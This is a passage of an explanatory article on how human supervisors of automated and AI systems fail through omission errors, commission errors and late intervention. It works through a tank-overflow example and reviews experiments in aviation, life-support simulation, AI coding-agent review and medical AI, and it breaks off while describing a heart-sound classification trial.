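# Commission, omission and late intervention: three ways in which people fail when supervising automated systems

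## What does a supervisor of an automated system do, and how can the supervisor fail?

Automated systems fly aircraft, run chemical plants, keep cars in their lanes, mark suspicious areas on medical scans and carry out long tasks on computers. Most have a supervisor, or operator, who watches them and must correct, override or stop them when they go wrong. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control.

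Supervisors fail in three main ways. They may act on wrong advice from the system, which psychologists call a commission error. They may fail to act on a problem because the system did not report it, which is an omission error. Or they may take the right action late, possibly too late to prevent the harm.

### The supervisor's job

The word "supervisory" comes from the management of people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) applies the term to a person who supervises a computer instead of staff. In the strict sense, the computer measures the process, acts on it and measures again, while the person sets the goals and makes occasional adjustments. The broader sense also includes a computer that only condenses data into displays, or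 that expands a person's command into detailed steps. In either case, the computer may mainly carry out orders or mainly give advice.

A simple example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming as the doors close and presses the "door open" button. Supervising a nuclear plant is harder. Its emergency systems start automatically in extreme conditions, but the operators must take the follow-up actions, and they manage less threatening faults entirely on their own.

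Sheridan and Hennessy describe the same cycle of work for the supervisor of any machine: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene where necessary, and learn from the result. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis deserves to be a separate step because a supervisor can see that something is wrong well before knowing what it is.

The three errors arise in monitoring and intervening, which are roughly the tasks that automation leaves to people. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, whose job is then essentially to watch the automatic system and take over, or call somebody more experienced, when it isn't working correctly.

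Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of artificial intelligence in much the same terms, as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce risk. In one of their examples, software looks for bleeding in head scans and a senior radiologist audits the resulting decisions. They also warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A person with no working means of intervention is a supervisor in name only, and it makes little sense to accuse that person of intervening late.

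### The system's failure and the supervisor's error

An automation failure occurs when the automated system acts wrongly, gives wrong advice or fails to report a problem. The term refers to the system's errors, not the supervisor's. A silent failure is an automation failure that triggers no alarm or message.

Automation can fail even when no part is broken. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) include cases where a system works exactly as programmed but in circumstances its designers did not foresee, where person and machine coordinate poorly, and where several automated functions interfere with one another. They also include sensor faults that remove or corrupt a function, because the function is what matters to the operator, even if an engineer might consider the sensor separate from the automation.

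Their account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows why the two kinds of error need separate names. The automation failed when a flight-control function called MCAS, acting on false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, repeatedly trimmed the aircraft nose-down. The designers had expected pilots to deal with this through an existing checklist procedure, but the same instrument fault set off many other alarms, and the pilots were already busy diagnosing those when the trim began to move. Calling the whole event "human error" or "computer error" explains neither the automation failure nor the pilots' response to it.

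Accident rates can also hide how well a supervisor catches failures. Suppose one controller fails once in 1,000 runs and its supervisor misses half of the failures. Another controller fails once in 100 runs, and its supervisor misses one failure in twenty. Both pairs produce one accident in 2,000 runs, but the first supervisor misses ten times as large a share of failures as the second. This difference is visible only if we count the failures, which are the supervisor's opportunities to err.

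### One fault, second by second

For example, a supervisor might oversee the filling of a 400-litre tank. Water runs in at 2 litres per second, and an automatic controller should close the inlet valve when the level reaches a fill mark at 320 litres. When the tank is half full, the controller's level sensor sticks at 200 litres, so the controller leaves the valve open, and it raises no alarm. An independent gauge beside the controller's display has its own float and shows the true level. The supervisor can close the valve by hand at any time.

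The 200 litres of free space will fill in 100 seconds, and then the tank will overflow. The table compares two supervisors during the same fault, with times in seconds after the sensor sticks.

| Point on the timeline | What it means | Timely supervisor | Late supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault begins | The sensor sticks | 0 | 0 |
| Cue becomes visible | The gauge stands readably above the frozen display | 10 | 10 |
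| Supervisor notices | The supervisor sees that the two readings differ | 45 | 67 |
| Supervisor diagnoses | The supervisor concludes that the sensor is wrong and the gauge right | 60 | 82 |
| Supervisor decides | The supervisor settles on closing the valve by hand | 64 | 86 |
| Supervisor acts | The supervisor operates the valve | 70 | 92 |
| Action takes effect | The water stops rising | 70 | 92 |

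To judge a supervisor's performance, we add two more points to this sequence. The first is the target time, by which a competent supervisor should have acted. Whoever judges the performance must set it before seeing the data. In the tank example, suppose competent supervisors look at the gauge at least every 45 seconds and need up to 25 seconds to act after noticing the cue. The cue appears at 10 seconds, so the target time is 10 + 45 + 25 = 80 seconds.

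The point of no return is the time after which no action can prevent the main harm. The tank's valve shuts almost at once, so the point of no return is when the tank overflows, at about 100 seconds. If the valve instead let water through at full rate for 15 seconds before shutting, the overflow would still come at 100 seconds, but the point of no return would be at 85. The late supervisor would then have failed to prevent the overflow. The safety margin is the time between the supervisor's action and the point of no return. With the fast valve, it is 30 seconds for the timely supervisor and 8 for the late one.

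Reactor safety analysts work with a similar timeline. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, set out a method by which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC, estimates how likely plant personnel are to fail at a needed action. It compares two durations:

- time available = the whole window before action stops being beneficial, minus the delay until the operators have received the cue
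- time required = time for detecting, understanding and deciding, plus time for carrying out the action

The late supervisor has 100 − 67 = 33 seconds available and needs 19 + 6 = 25, which again leaves 8 seconds. Under the NRC guidance, the time required runs until the plant has reached the desired condition. Cooling a reactor down takes far longer than starting the cooldown, so an analyst who counted only the time until the operator touched the controls would greatly underestimate the time required.

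Neither duration is exact. The NRC document notes that an analyst can calculate the time a tank takes to reach a given level from flow rates and volumes, and it recommends a range over a single figure. If the inflow varies between 1.9 and 2.1 litres per second, the tank overflows between 95 and 105 seconds. The time people take varies more, because most crews finish an action in about the same time but a few need much longer. The method therefore gives each duration a probability distribution and calculates the chance that the time required exceeds the time available.

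The tank's timeline differs from the NRC's in two ways. The NRC's "cue received" covers both the appearance of the cue and the operators' acknowledgement of it. The tank's timeline separates the two because, in a silent failure, the gauge can show the right level for a minute before anybody looks. The tank's timeline also adds a target time to the NRC's single deadline, the end of the useful window.

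The two supervisors in the table think and move at the same speed, so the 22-second difference between them arises entirely before they notice anything. A third supervisor might notice at 45 seconds, spend 37 seconds doubting the gauge, and also close the valve at 92 seconds. Someone who knew only when the valve closed could not tell that one of these late supervisors needed to look sooner and the other needed to reason faster.

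The cue itself can also come late. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects. If the tank had a slow leak and a working sensor, the controller would let in more water to hold the level, and the gauge would show nothing unusual until the inlet was wide open and could no longer keep up.

### Where each error falls

The late supervisor's action at 92 seconds is a late intervention, meaning a correct action taken after the target time. It succeeded because it came before the point of no return. The same action at 105 seconds would also be a late intervention, but it would fail because it could only limit the spill.

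A fourth supervisor makes an omission error. This supervisor watches the controller's display, which shows a steady 200 litres and no alarm, and never looks at the gauge. Because the automation does not report the problem, the supervisor does not touch the valve, and the tank overflows at 100 seconds.

A commission error requires a different fault. On another day, the water is at the fill mark and the inlet is correctly shut, but an advisory display shows a false message that the tank is leaking and the operator must open the inlet fully. Although the gauge shows a steady level, the supervisor opens the inlet. The remaining 80 litres of space fill in 40 seconds, and the tank overflows. Acting quickly does not help here, because a supervisor who hesitated for a minute would have had time to see that the level was not falling.

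The grid sets what the automation does against what the supervisor does.

| | Supervisor acts promptly | Supervisor acts late | Supervisor does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Automation works correctly** | Unneeded intervention | Unneeded intervention (no target time applies) | Correct monitoring |
| **Automation fails silently** | Timely intervention | Late intervention | Omission error |
| **Automation gives wrong advice** | Commission error, if the action is the one advised | Commission error, after a delay | Correct refusal |

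An unneeded intervention occurs when a supervisor overrides automation that was working correctly. For example, a distrustful supervisor might shut the inlet at 250 litres even though the sensor is working correctly. The grid includes unneeded interventions because a supervisor could avoid every omission by overriding the controller on every run, but would never get a full tank.

Real episodes can span more than one cell. The supervisor who opened the inlet on false advice might look at the gauge 30 seconds later and close the valve again, making a commission error and then recovering from it. True alarms also complicate classification. If the controller had reported its own stuck sensor, a correct response at 92 seconds would still be late, but failing to respond would not count as an omission error as defined here, because the automation did report the problem. Measurement rules determine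 how to score such cases.

The terms "omission" and "commission" were in use before they were applied to automated aids. In reactor analysis, they can describe errors that involve no automated aid. The NRC gives the example of an operator who switches off the wrong one of two neighbouring pumps, which is an error of omission because the intended pump is left running and an error of commission because the other is stopped. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined the terms for automated aids in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from their joint programme, Skitka describes omission errors as failures to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. Commission errors happen when people follow an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite contrary indications.

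The words "other available information" matter a great deal. In the experiment that opens Skitka's report, the aid could fail while the gauges stayed accurate, and the participants who used the aid knew this. The tank has the same arrangement. Without its gauge, we couldn't fairly say that a supervisor who let the tank overflow had made an error.

### Bias, complacency, awareness and checking

Four more terms describe what may lie behind an error, or prevent it.

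Automation bias is the tendency to use automated cues instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define it more broadly in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system. On either definition, a supervisor can have the bias without making an error, for example by obeying every message unchecked on a day when every message is right.

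Complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than its real reliability warrants. Rarely checking a controller that almost never fails may therefore be sensible. Researchers have typically studied complacency and automation bias separately, as Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) noted in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which reviews them together.

Situation awareness is the supervisor's grasp of what the process is doing now and where it is heading. A supervisor who falls out of touch with the process loses this awareness, and NASA training slides link the loss to poor responses when automation fails. Regaining awareness takes time. Bainbridge reported that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas the supervisor of the tank has 100 seconds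 after being called without warning.

Verification means checking automated output against independent information before relying on it. A second display wired to the stuck sensor would not help, because it would show the same wrong reading as the first. Bainbridge argued that when a computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more variables, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The gauge on the tank allows this limited kind of check, since the operator can use it to see the water level but not to learn why the controller left the valve open.

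## Why do supervisors miss problems that the system does not report?

The supervisor who let the tank overflow had an accurate gauge within view but never looked at it. The usual explanation is that when a controller works correctly run after run, checking the gauge almost never reveals a problem, so the supervisor checks it less often and shifts attention to other work. Eventually the supervisor takes the lack of an alarm as a sign that all is well, which is usually correct but misses the cases where the controller fails without triggering an alarm.

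### What a look at the gauge is worth

Checking less often can begin as a sensible way to save time. Suppose that an overflow costs $1,000, that four checks of the gauge per run are enough to catch any stuck sensor, and that each check takes 50 cents' worth of time from other work. The checks then cost $2 per run. If the sensor sticks once in 100 runs, they prevent an average loss of $10 per run and are well worth making. If it sticks once in 1,000 runs, they prevent an average loss of only $1 per run, which is less than they cost. The break-even point is one failure in 500 runs.

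Looking at a gauge costs more when the supervisor has other tasks. If the supervisor must also fill a second tank by hand, each look at the first gauge might cost $1.50. Looking would then cost $6 per run and be worthwhile only if the sensor stuck more than about once in 167 runs. For a supervisor with nothing else to do, looking costs almost nothing, so it is worthwhile even when failures are very rare.

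The lack of an alarm is evidence too. Suppose the sensor sticks once in 100 runs, but the controller tests itself and reports 95% of stuck sensors. In a run with no report, the chance that the sensor has stuck is only about 1 in 2,000, and checking it is no longer worthwhile. A supervisor who takes silence as good news is therefore reasoning correctly if the self-test can detect the fault. But the supervisor can't tell from the silence whether it can. If the self-test relies on the same stuck sensor, it will never report the problem, and the chance stays at 1 in 100 however long the alarm is quiet.

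Supervisors learn how often checking is useful from experience rather than by doing these calculations, and silent failures distort that experience. If a failure does no harm and nobody notices it, the supervisor remembers the run as a success.

### Steady reliability and competing tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an early and influential experiment that varied both the automation's consistency and the supervisor's other work. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and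 switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at catching the automation's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, however, participants caught the failures very efficiently in both conditions. The tank arithmetic predicts this result when checking the system takes no time away from other work.

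The effect of constancy is harder to explain as a trade-off between the effort of checking and its benefit. Some participants with constant automation had a routine that missed many malfunctions, so checking should have been well worth the effort. Perhaps people whose automation behaves the same way all session form an opinion of it and stop testing that opinion. If the automation keeps changing, people have to keep checking to know how good it currently is.

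Fairly simple learning may be enough to produce this pattern. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of human performance that uses a network of simple connected units. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the effect of periodically handing control back to the operator. It does this without including laziness or misplaced loyalty, so neither is necessary for the effect, although either might still contribute to it in people.

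Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. In their model, which centres on attention, the automation's reliability and consistency, the operator's attitudes and the workload influence how much attention the operator gives to the underlying information. An operator with too little attention to spare may stop looking at a gauge, or may look at it without taking in the reading. Neither lapse does any damage while the automation works. Each uneventful hour makes the operator more likely to carry on in the same way, and noticing a failure makes this less likely.

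People can look at a reading without taking it in. The tank arithmetic leaves this out because it assumes that every look succeeds. Such failures also make omissions harder to study, because a record of where people looked would not be enough to tell whether they had been monitoring.

### The same events with and without an aid

People miss things even without automation, especially during long and dull tasks, so automation may have little to do with omission errors. Testing this requires a group of people who face the same events with no automation to rely on.

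Skitka describes such a test in the first experiment of the NASA report. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, a little over an hour in all. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and another whenever a gauge moved into its red zone.

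Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these map and gauge events and told them what to do. The experimenters had told these students that only the aid could fail. The other half had only the gauges and the map.

The aid gave correct instructions on 88 of the 100 events, no instructions on six and wrong instructions on six. On the events without instructions, the researchers counted a miss only if the student did not respond at all, and a gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds. The table gives average results per student.

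| Events | Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct instructions from the aid | Correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 with no message from the aid | Missed events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 with wrong instructions from the aid | Instructions obeyed | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| All 100 | Correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The discussion in the NASA report puts students with the aid at 65% accuracy on the silent events, which would mean about 2.1 misses out of six instead of 2.44. The higher number is correct. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) published the experiment in a journal as *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the article's miss rates as 41% with the aid and 3% without it. The 41% rate matches 2.44 misses out of six.

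In the NASA report, students with the aid got 83.03 ordinary events right, responded to 3.56 of the silent ones and resisted 2.08 of the wrong instructions. These add up to the overall score in the table, 88.67, which confirms the figures. The 65% that doesn't match them is probably the commission rate, because students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%.

Students with the aid did better over all 100 events, but students without it did better on the events where the aid failed. The journal article's abstract can also mislead readers with its statement that students without automation outperformed those with it.

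These results are evidence against the idea that omissions are ordinary lapses. Both groups faced the same six events during the same tasks, and the students without the aid missed hardly any. If their 0.18 misses are the normal rate, ordinary lapses explain only about 7% of the misses in the aided group. The comparison isn't perfect, since the aid also added a panel of messages that may have drawn some attention away from the gauges, but that distraction would still be an effect of having the aid.

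An ordinary loss of vigilance does play some part over longer periods. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), the automation failed once during a 30-minute session, and more participants caught the failure if it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. This was true even for people with a simple task, which looks like the familiar decline in alertness during dull work. People with a single complex task did equally well early and late. But tiredness or boredom cannot easily explain the 1993 result, because the participants with constant and changeable automation had worked for the same length of time.

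Some of the students in Skitka's experiment seem to have treated the aid as a colleague who was handling the monitoring. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" for events tended to miss more of the events it did not report, with a correlation of 0.44. According to Aviation Today, Skitka and colleagues compared this to social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort in a group than alone. However, the students answered the questions after the flights, so some may have been rationalising their behaviour.

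### Checking without finding the fault

The flight experiments used gauges that anybody could read at a glance, but supervisors of AI systems often have to judge long pieces of work without such gauges. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people supervising an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request.

Each participant worked on six short Python tasks. In two, the agent produced correct code. In another two, its code had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They knew that the checks covered only basic functions and that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

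The participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The rate ranged across tasks from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

Few of these misses happened because a participant did not check at all. The researchers combined messages, program runs and edits into a record of what each participant did, so the 43 unfixed defects can be sorted by where the checking went wrong.

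| What the participant did | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

The last four are not omission errors as defined here, because the participants had noticed the problem. That leaves 39 omissions, and in 33 of them the participant had done some checking beyond what was supplied.

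In a billing task, for example, the agent had to write code that kept a running total of a customer's charges, and the planted defect made the code ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. To find the defect by testing, the participant had to consider that refunds might go wrong.

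Many of these supervisors were still looking when they missed the problem, but at things that could not have shown it to them. Those who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, and may have been reading or thinking. Eye movements did not reliably distinguish those who succeeded from those who failed.

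Lack of skill probably explains some of the misses. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The study also had no group that reviewed the same code without an agent or a set of passing checks, so it doesn't show, as Skitka's experiment does, how many of the defects people would have missed anyway.

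Some people still seem to have taken the absence of a reported problem as good news. One participant said of the tests and the supplied checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one person said they seldom went through a coding agent's work "unless it is not working". A passing check is arguably more reassuring than silence, because it looks like positive evidence that the work is right.

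A visible failure seems to have briefly broken this habit. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. This fits the 2010 model, in which noticing a failure restores attention and later successes reduce it. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

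### Is it reasonable to look less?

A supervisor who misses a rare failure may have had bad luck, so to show that somebody was complacent, we need to know how often they should have looked. The 1993 experiment does not establish this. Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught fewer failures than the others, but the others may have been looking more often than was worthwhile.

In Skitka's experiment, students who had the aid got about five more events right out of 100 than students who didn't. They got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The total weights every event equally, so the advantage disappears if a failure matters more than about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary event. In a real cockpit, a failure could easily matter far more than that.

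This calculation compares having an aid with having none, but supervisors rarely make that choice. They normally have the aid already and decide only how often to look at the gauges. Looking less makes sense if the time saved improves something else, but in this experiment it is hard to find any improvement except in the responses that the aid prompted directly. The students with the aid were not significantly better at the joystick task, and they reported as much difficulty and effort as the other group.

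The aid announced 94% of events, but its users guessed afterwards that it had announced only about 81%. If they believed this during the flights, they had more reason to watch the gauges than if they had known the true rate, yet they missed 41% of the events that the aid did not announce.

Beliefs about the aid may still have had some influence. Skitka's text says that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall results contradictory. But the report correlates errors with the percentage of events that students thought the aid had got wrong, and the correlations are negative. On that reading, students who expected more failures made fewer errors, which would make sense if they looked more often.

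The reply is stronger for the coding tasks, where participants who checked carefully took nearly twice as long. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort. For a throwaway script, avoiding a defect may well not be worth five extra minutes of checking.

But somebody who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result, and these participants were not. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done. In the second round, the participants fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, mainly because they chose better checks and understood the results better. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, and it was still 3.94 for the defects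 they failed to fix.

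## Why do supervisors act on wrong automated advice?

The supervisor who opened the inlet because of a false leak message had a gauge that showed a steady level. Perhaps the supervisor never looked at it, or looked without taking in the reading, or read it correctly and believed the message anyway. The tank overflows in every case, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the outcome, or from a count of errors such as the one from Skitka's flight experiment, where students obeyed most of the wrong instructions. The explanation matters because a rule that supervisors must open the gauge before acting would help only those who don't look.

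### Three routes to the same mistake

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, separated these explanations using a simulation that recorded what people looked at. Participants supervised a space capsule's life-support system, which normally kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits automatically. When a part failed, an alarm came on, and the participant had to identify the fault and order the matching repair. The repair took a minute, during which the participant controlled the affected system by hand. A wrong order left the fault in place.

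An automated aid offered a diagnosis of each fault. Participants could check it against readings from tanks, flow meters and graphs, but each reading was hidden until they clicked on it, and then stayed visible for 10 seconds. The researchers had worked out which readings each diagnosis required, so they could tell from the log of clicks whether a participant had checked it fully. The simplest faults took two readings to check, and harder ones took three or four. The hardest took two readings and two adjustments to the system, to see how it responded.

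The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid, and the other three had aids with different degrees of automation:

- The first aid only gave a diagnosis.
- The second also listed the actions needed.
- The third carried out those actions once the participant approved.

The researchers warned participants who had an aid that it was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly before getting one wrong.

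Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard. Six people made the error with the first aid, seven with the second and five with the third, so the degree of automation made no clear difference. With only 14 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which wrong information did more damage when the aid also recommended what to do. In the life-support simulation, the third aid did affect checking. Its users settled on a diagnosis in 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the others, and they often skipped the adjustments needed to check the hardest faults.

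Of the 18 people who made the error, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Participants who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading. Those who missed it spent about as long as they had when the aid was right, which suggests that nothing had struck them as odd.

A second experiment tested this more directly. Another 88 students used the most automated aid. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked the students what they had checked and what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis.

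| Route to the error | How the researchers recognised it | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check | Did not open all the necessary readings | 7 of 18 | 6 of 11 |
| Looking without taking in | Opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed | 11 of 18, together with discounting | 4 of 11 |
| Discounting | Reported the contradiction correctly but followed the aid | See above | 1 of 11 |

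Ignorance of the system is an unlikely explanation. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the second experiment, states that participants first had to pass a test of their skills without the aid.

The evidence that people looked at a reading without taking it in is weaker, because it relies on memory. Three of the four people in that row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. They may have seen what they expected to see, or read the value correctly and misremembered it a moment later. Only four of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis had similar trouble, but they had more reason to remember the reading because they had just based their answer on it. The viewing times from the first experiment don't rely on memory, and they support the same conclusion.

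Discounting accounted for only one of the 11 errors. It looks rare here, but 11 errors are too few to estimate how rare, and the true share could be as high as about 40%.

The second experiment also varied participants' experience before the final failure. Nine of 44 followed the wrong diagnosis when it was the first wrong one they had seen, but only two of 44 did when the aid had also failed at the start of the session. A longer run of correct diagnoses made little difference. Six of 44 people made the error after seeing five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 made it after seeing 20. If these errors were caused by confidence in the aid building up steadily, there should have been more of them after the longer run.

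### The gauge against the computer

Skitka's NASA report describes three scenario studies of discounting. Students read what the computer indicated, what the gauges indicated and how reliable each was, and had to show that they understood the conflict between the two. Since no student could have missed the gauge readings, any who still favoured the computer must have been discounting the gauges.

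In the first study, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft and hearing a bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students had to choose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this story. The computer and the gauges were each 50%, 80% or 90% reliable (some passages of the report give the highest figure as 99%), and the nearest airport was close or far.

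The students mostly followed the more reliable source. If each choice is scored as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, the average is 0.01, so they had no overall preference for the computer.

Individual scores clustered around +0.33 and −0.33, so an average near zero could conceal two opposing camps. However, the camps may differ only in which source they follow when both are equally reliable, as they were in six of the 18 versions. Somebody who followed the computer in those six versions and the better source in the other 12 would score 6/18, or 0.33.

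The other two studies tested whether people simply prefer doing something to doing nothing. In the flight experiment, wrong instructions always called for action, while the gauges generally called for doing nothing or something else. The false leak message in the tank example has the same feature. Skitka therefore wrote a story about a car engine for 69 students and one about a nuclear reactor for 61. Half of the students read that the computer reported overheating but the gauges did not, and the other half read that the gauges showed overheating but the computer did not report it.

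Again, the students showed no overall preference for the computer, but they preferred to act. Their average scores in the reactor story imply that they shut the reactor down about 68% of the time when the computer recommended it and 69% when the gauges indicated it. The preference for acting was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car story, students tended to stop if they were in a safe neighbourhood but had no clear preference in a dangerous one.

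Skitka regards this as a bias, because students sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But that can be sensible if one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose that overheating is as likely as not, that gauges with 80% reliability report it, and that a computer with 90% reliability reports no problem. If their errors are independent, the chance of overheating is:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

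Shutting down is then the better choice if a release of radioactivity would be more than about 2.25 times as bad as a needless power cut. Most people would think it far worse than that. In a real plant, where overheating is rare, the chance would be much lower, so the case for shutting down would be weaker.

People can make commission errors without a preference for action. In the life-support simulation, the right and wrong diagnoses both required a repair, and 18 of 42 people still ordered the wrong repair.

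Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they discount what they find. The scenarios are evidence that people don't discount what they find, at least when they have time to compare two stated percentages. But the scenarios can't show that the remaining errors come from failing to look, since people may look without taking in what they see.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

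The readings in the life-support simulation unmistakably contradicted the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who disagrees with a program about a scan often has only their own judgement of the image, and other doctors might judge it differently. That judgement may be easier to discount than a gauge reading.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a well-known experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

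| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these images wrong. The drop probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. As Sánchez points out, the simulated product was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

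*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a real AI model and compared each expert's judgements with and without its advice. First, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with the AI's estimates on screen. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second time limit.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. That rate understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. But experts might have changed some answers after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without the AI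 to show how many.

The experts' final estimates fell roughly midway between their own earlier estimates, which had a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, which had a weight of 0.44. Most experts did not simply copy the AI. Psychologists call this pull towards a given number anchoring. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% might settle on 30%, crossing the threshold without accepting the AI's figure. This doesn't fit neatly into the three routes, because the expert has neither ignored the evidence nor fully overruled it.

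Splitting the difference is often good practice, because the average of two estimates tends to be better than either if they are about equally accurate and their errors are independent. With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But their decisions near the threshold did not improve, as the AI led experts to the right side of it 29 times and to the wrong side 38 times.

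Participants made the same number of these wrong switches with and without time pressure, 19 in each condition. But under time pressure, their final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. Across all images, they also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, 0.48 compared with 0.41. The difference in error is based on only 38 cases, while the difference in weight is based on the whole experiment.

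*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that comes closer to isolating discounting. The researchers asked 48 participants, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its suggestions to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

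Half of the participants saw the AI's suggestion before classifying the sound. The other half first gave their own answer and could then revise it. The researchers expected answering first to protect people from wrong advice because it made them think for themselves.

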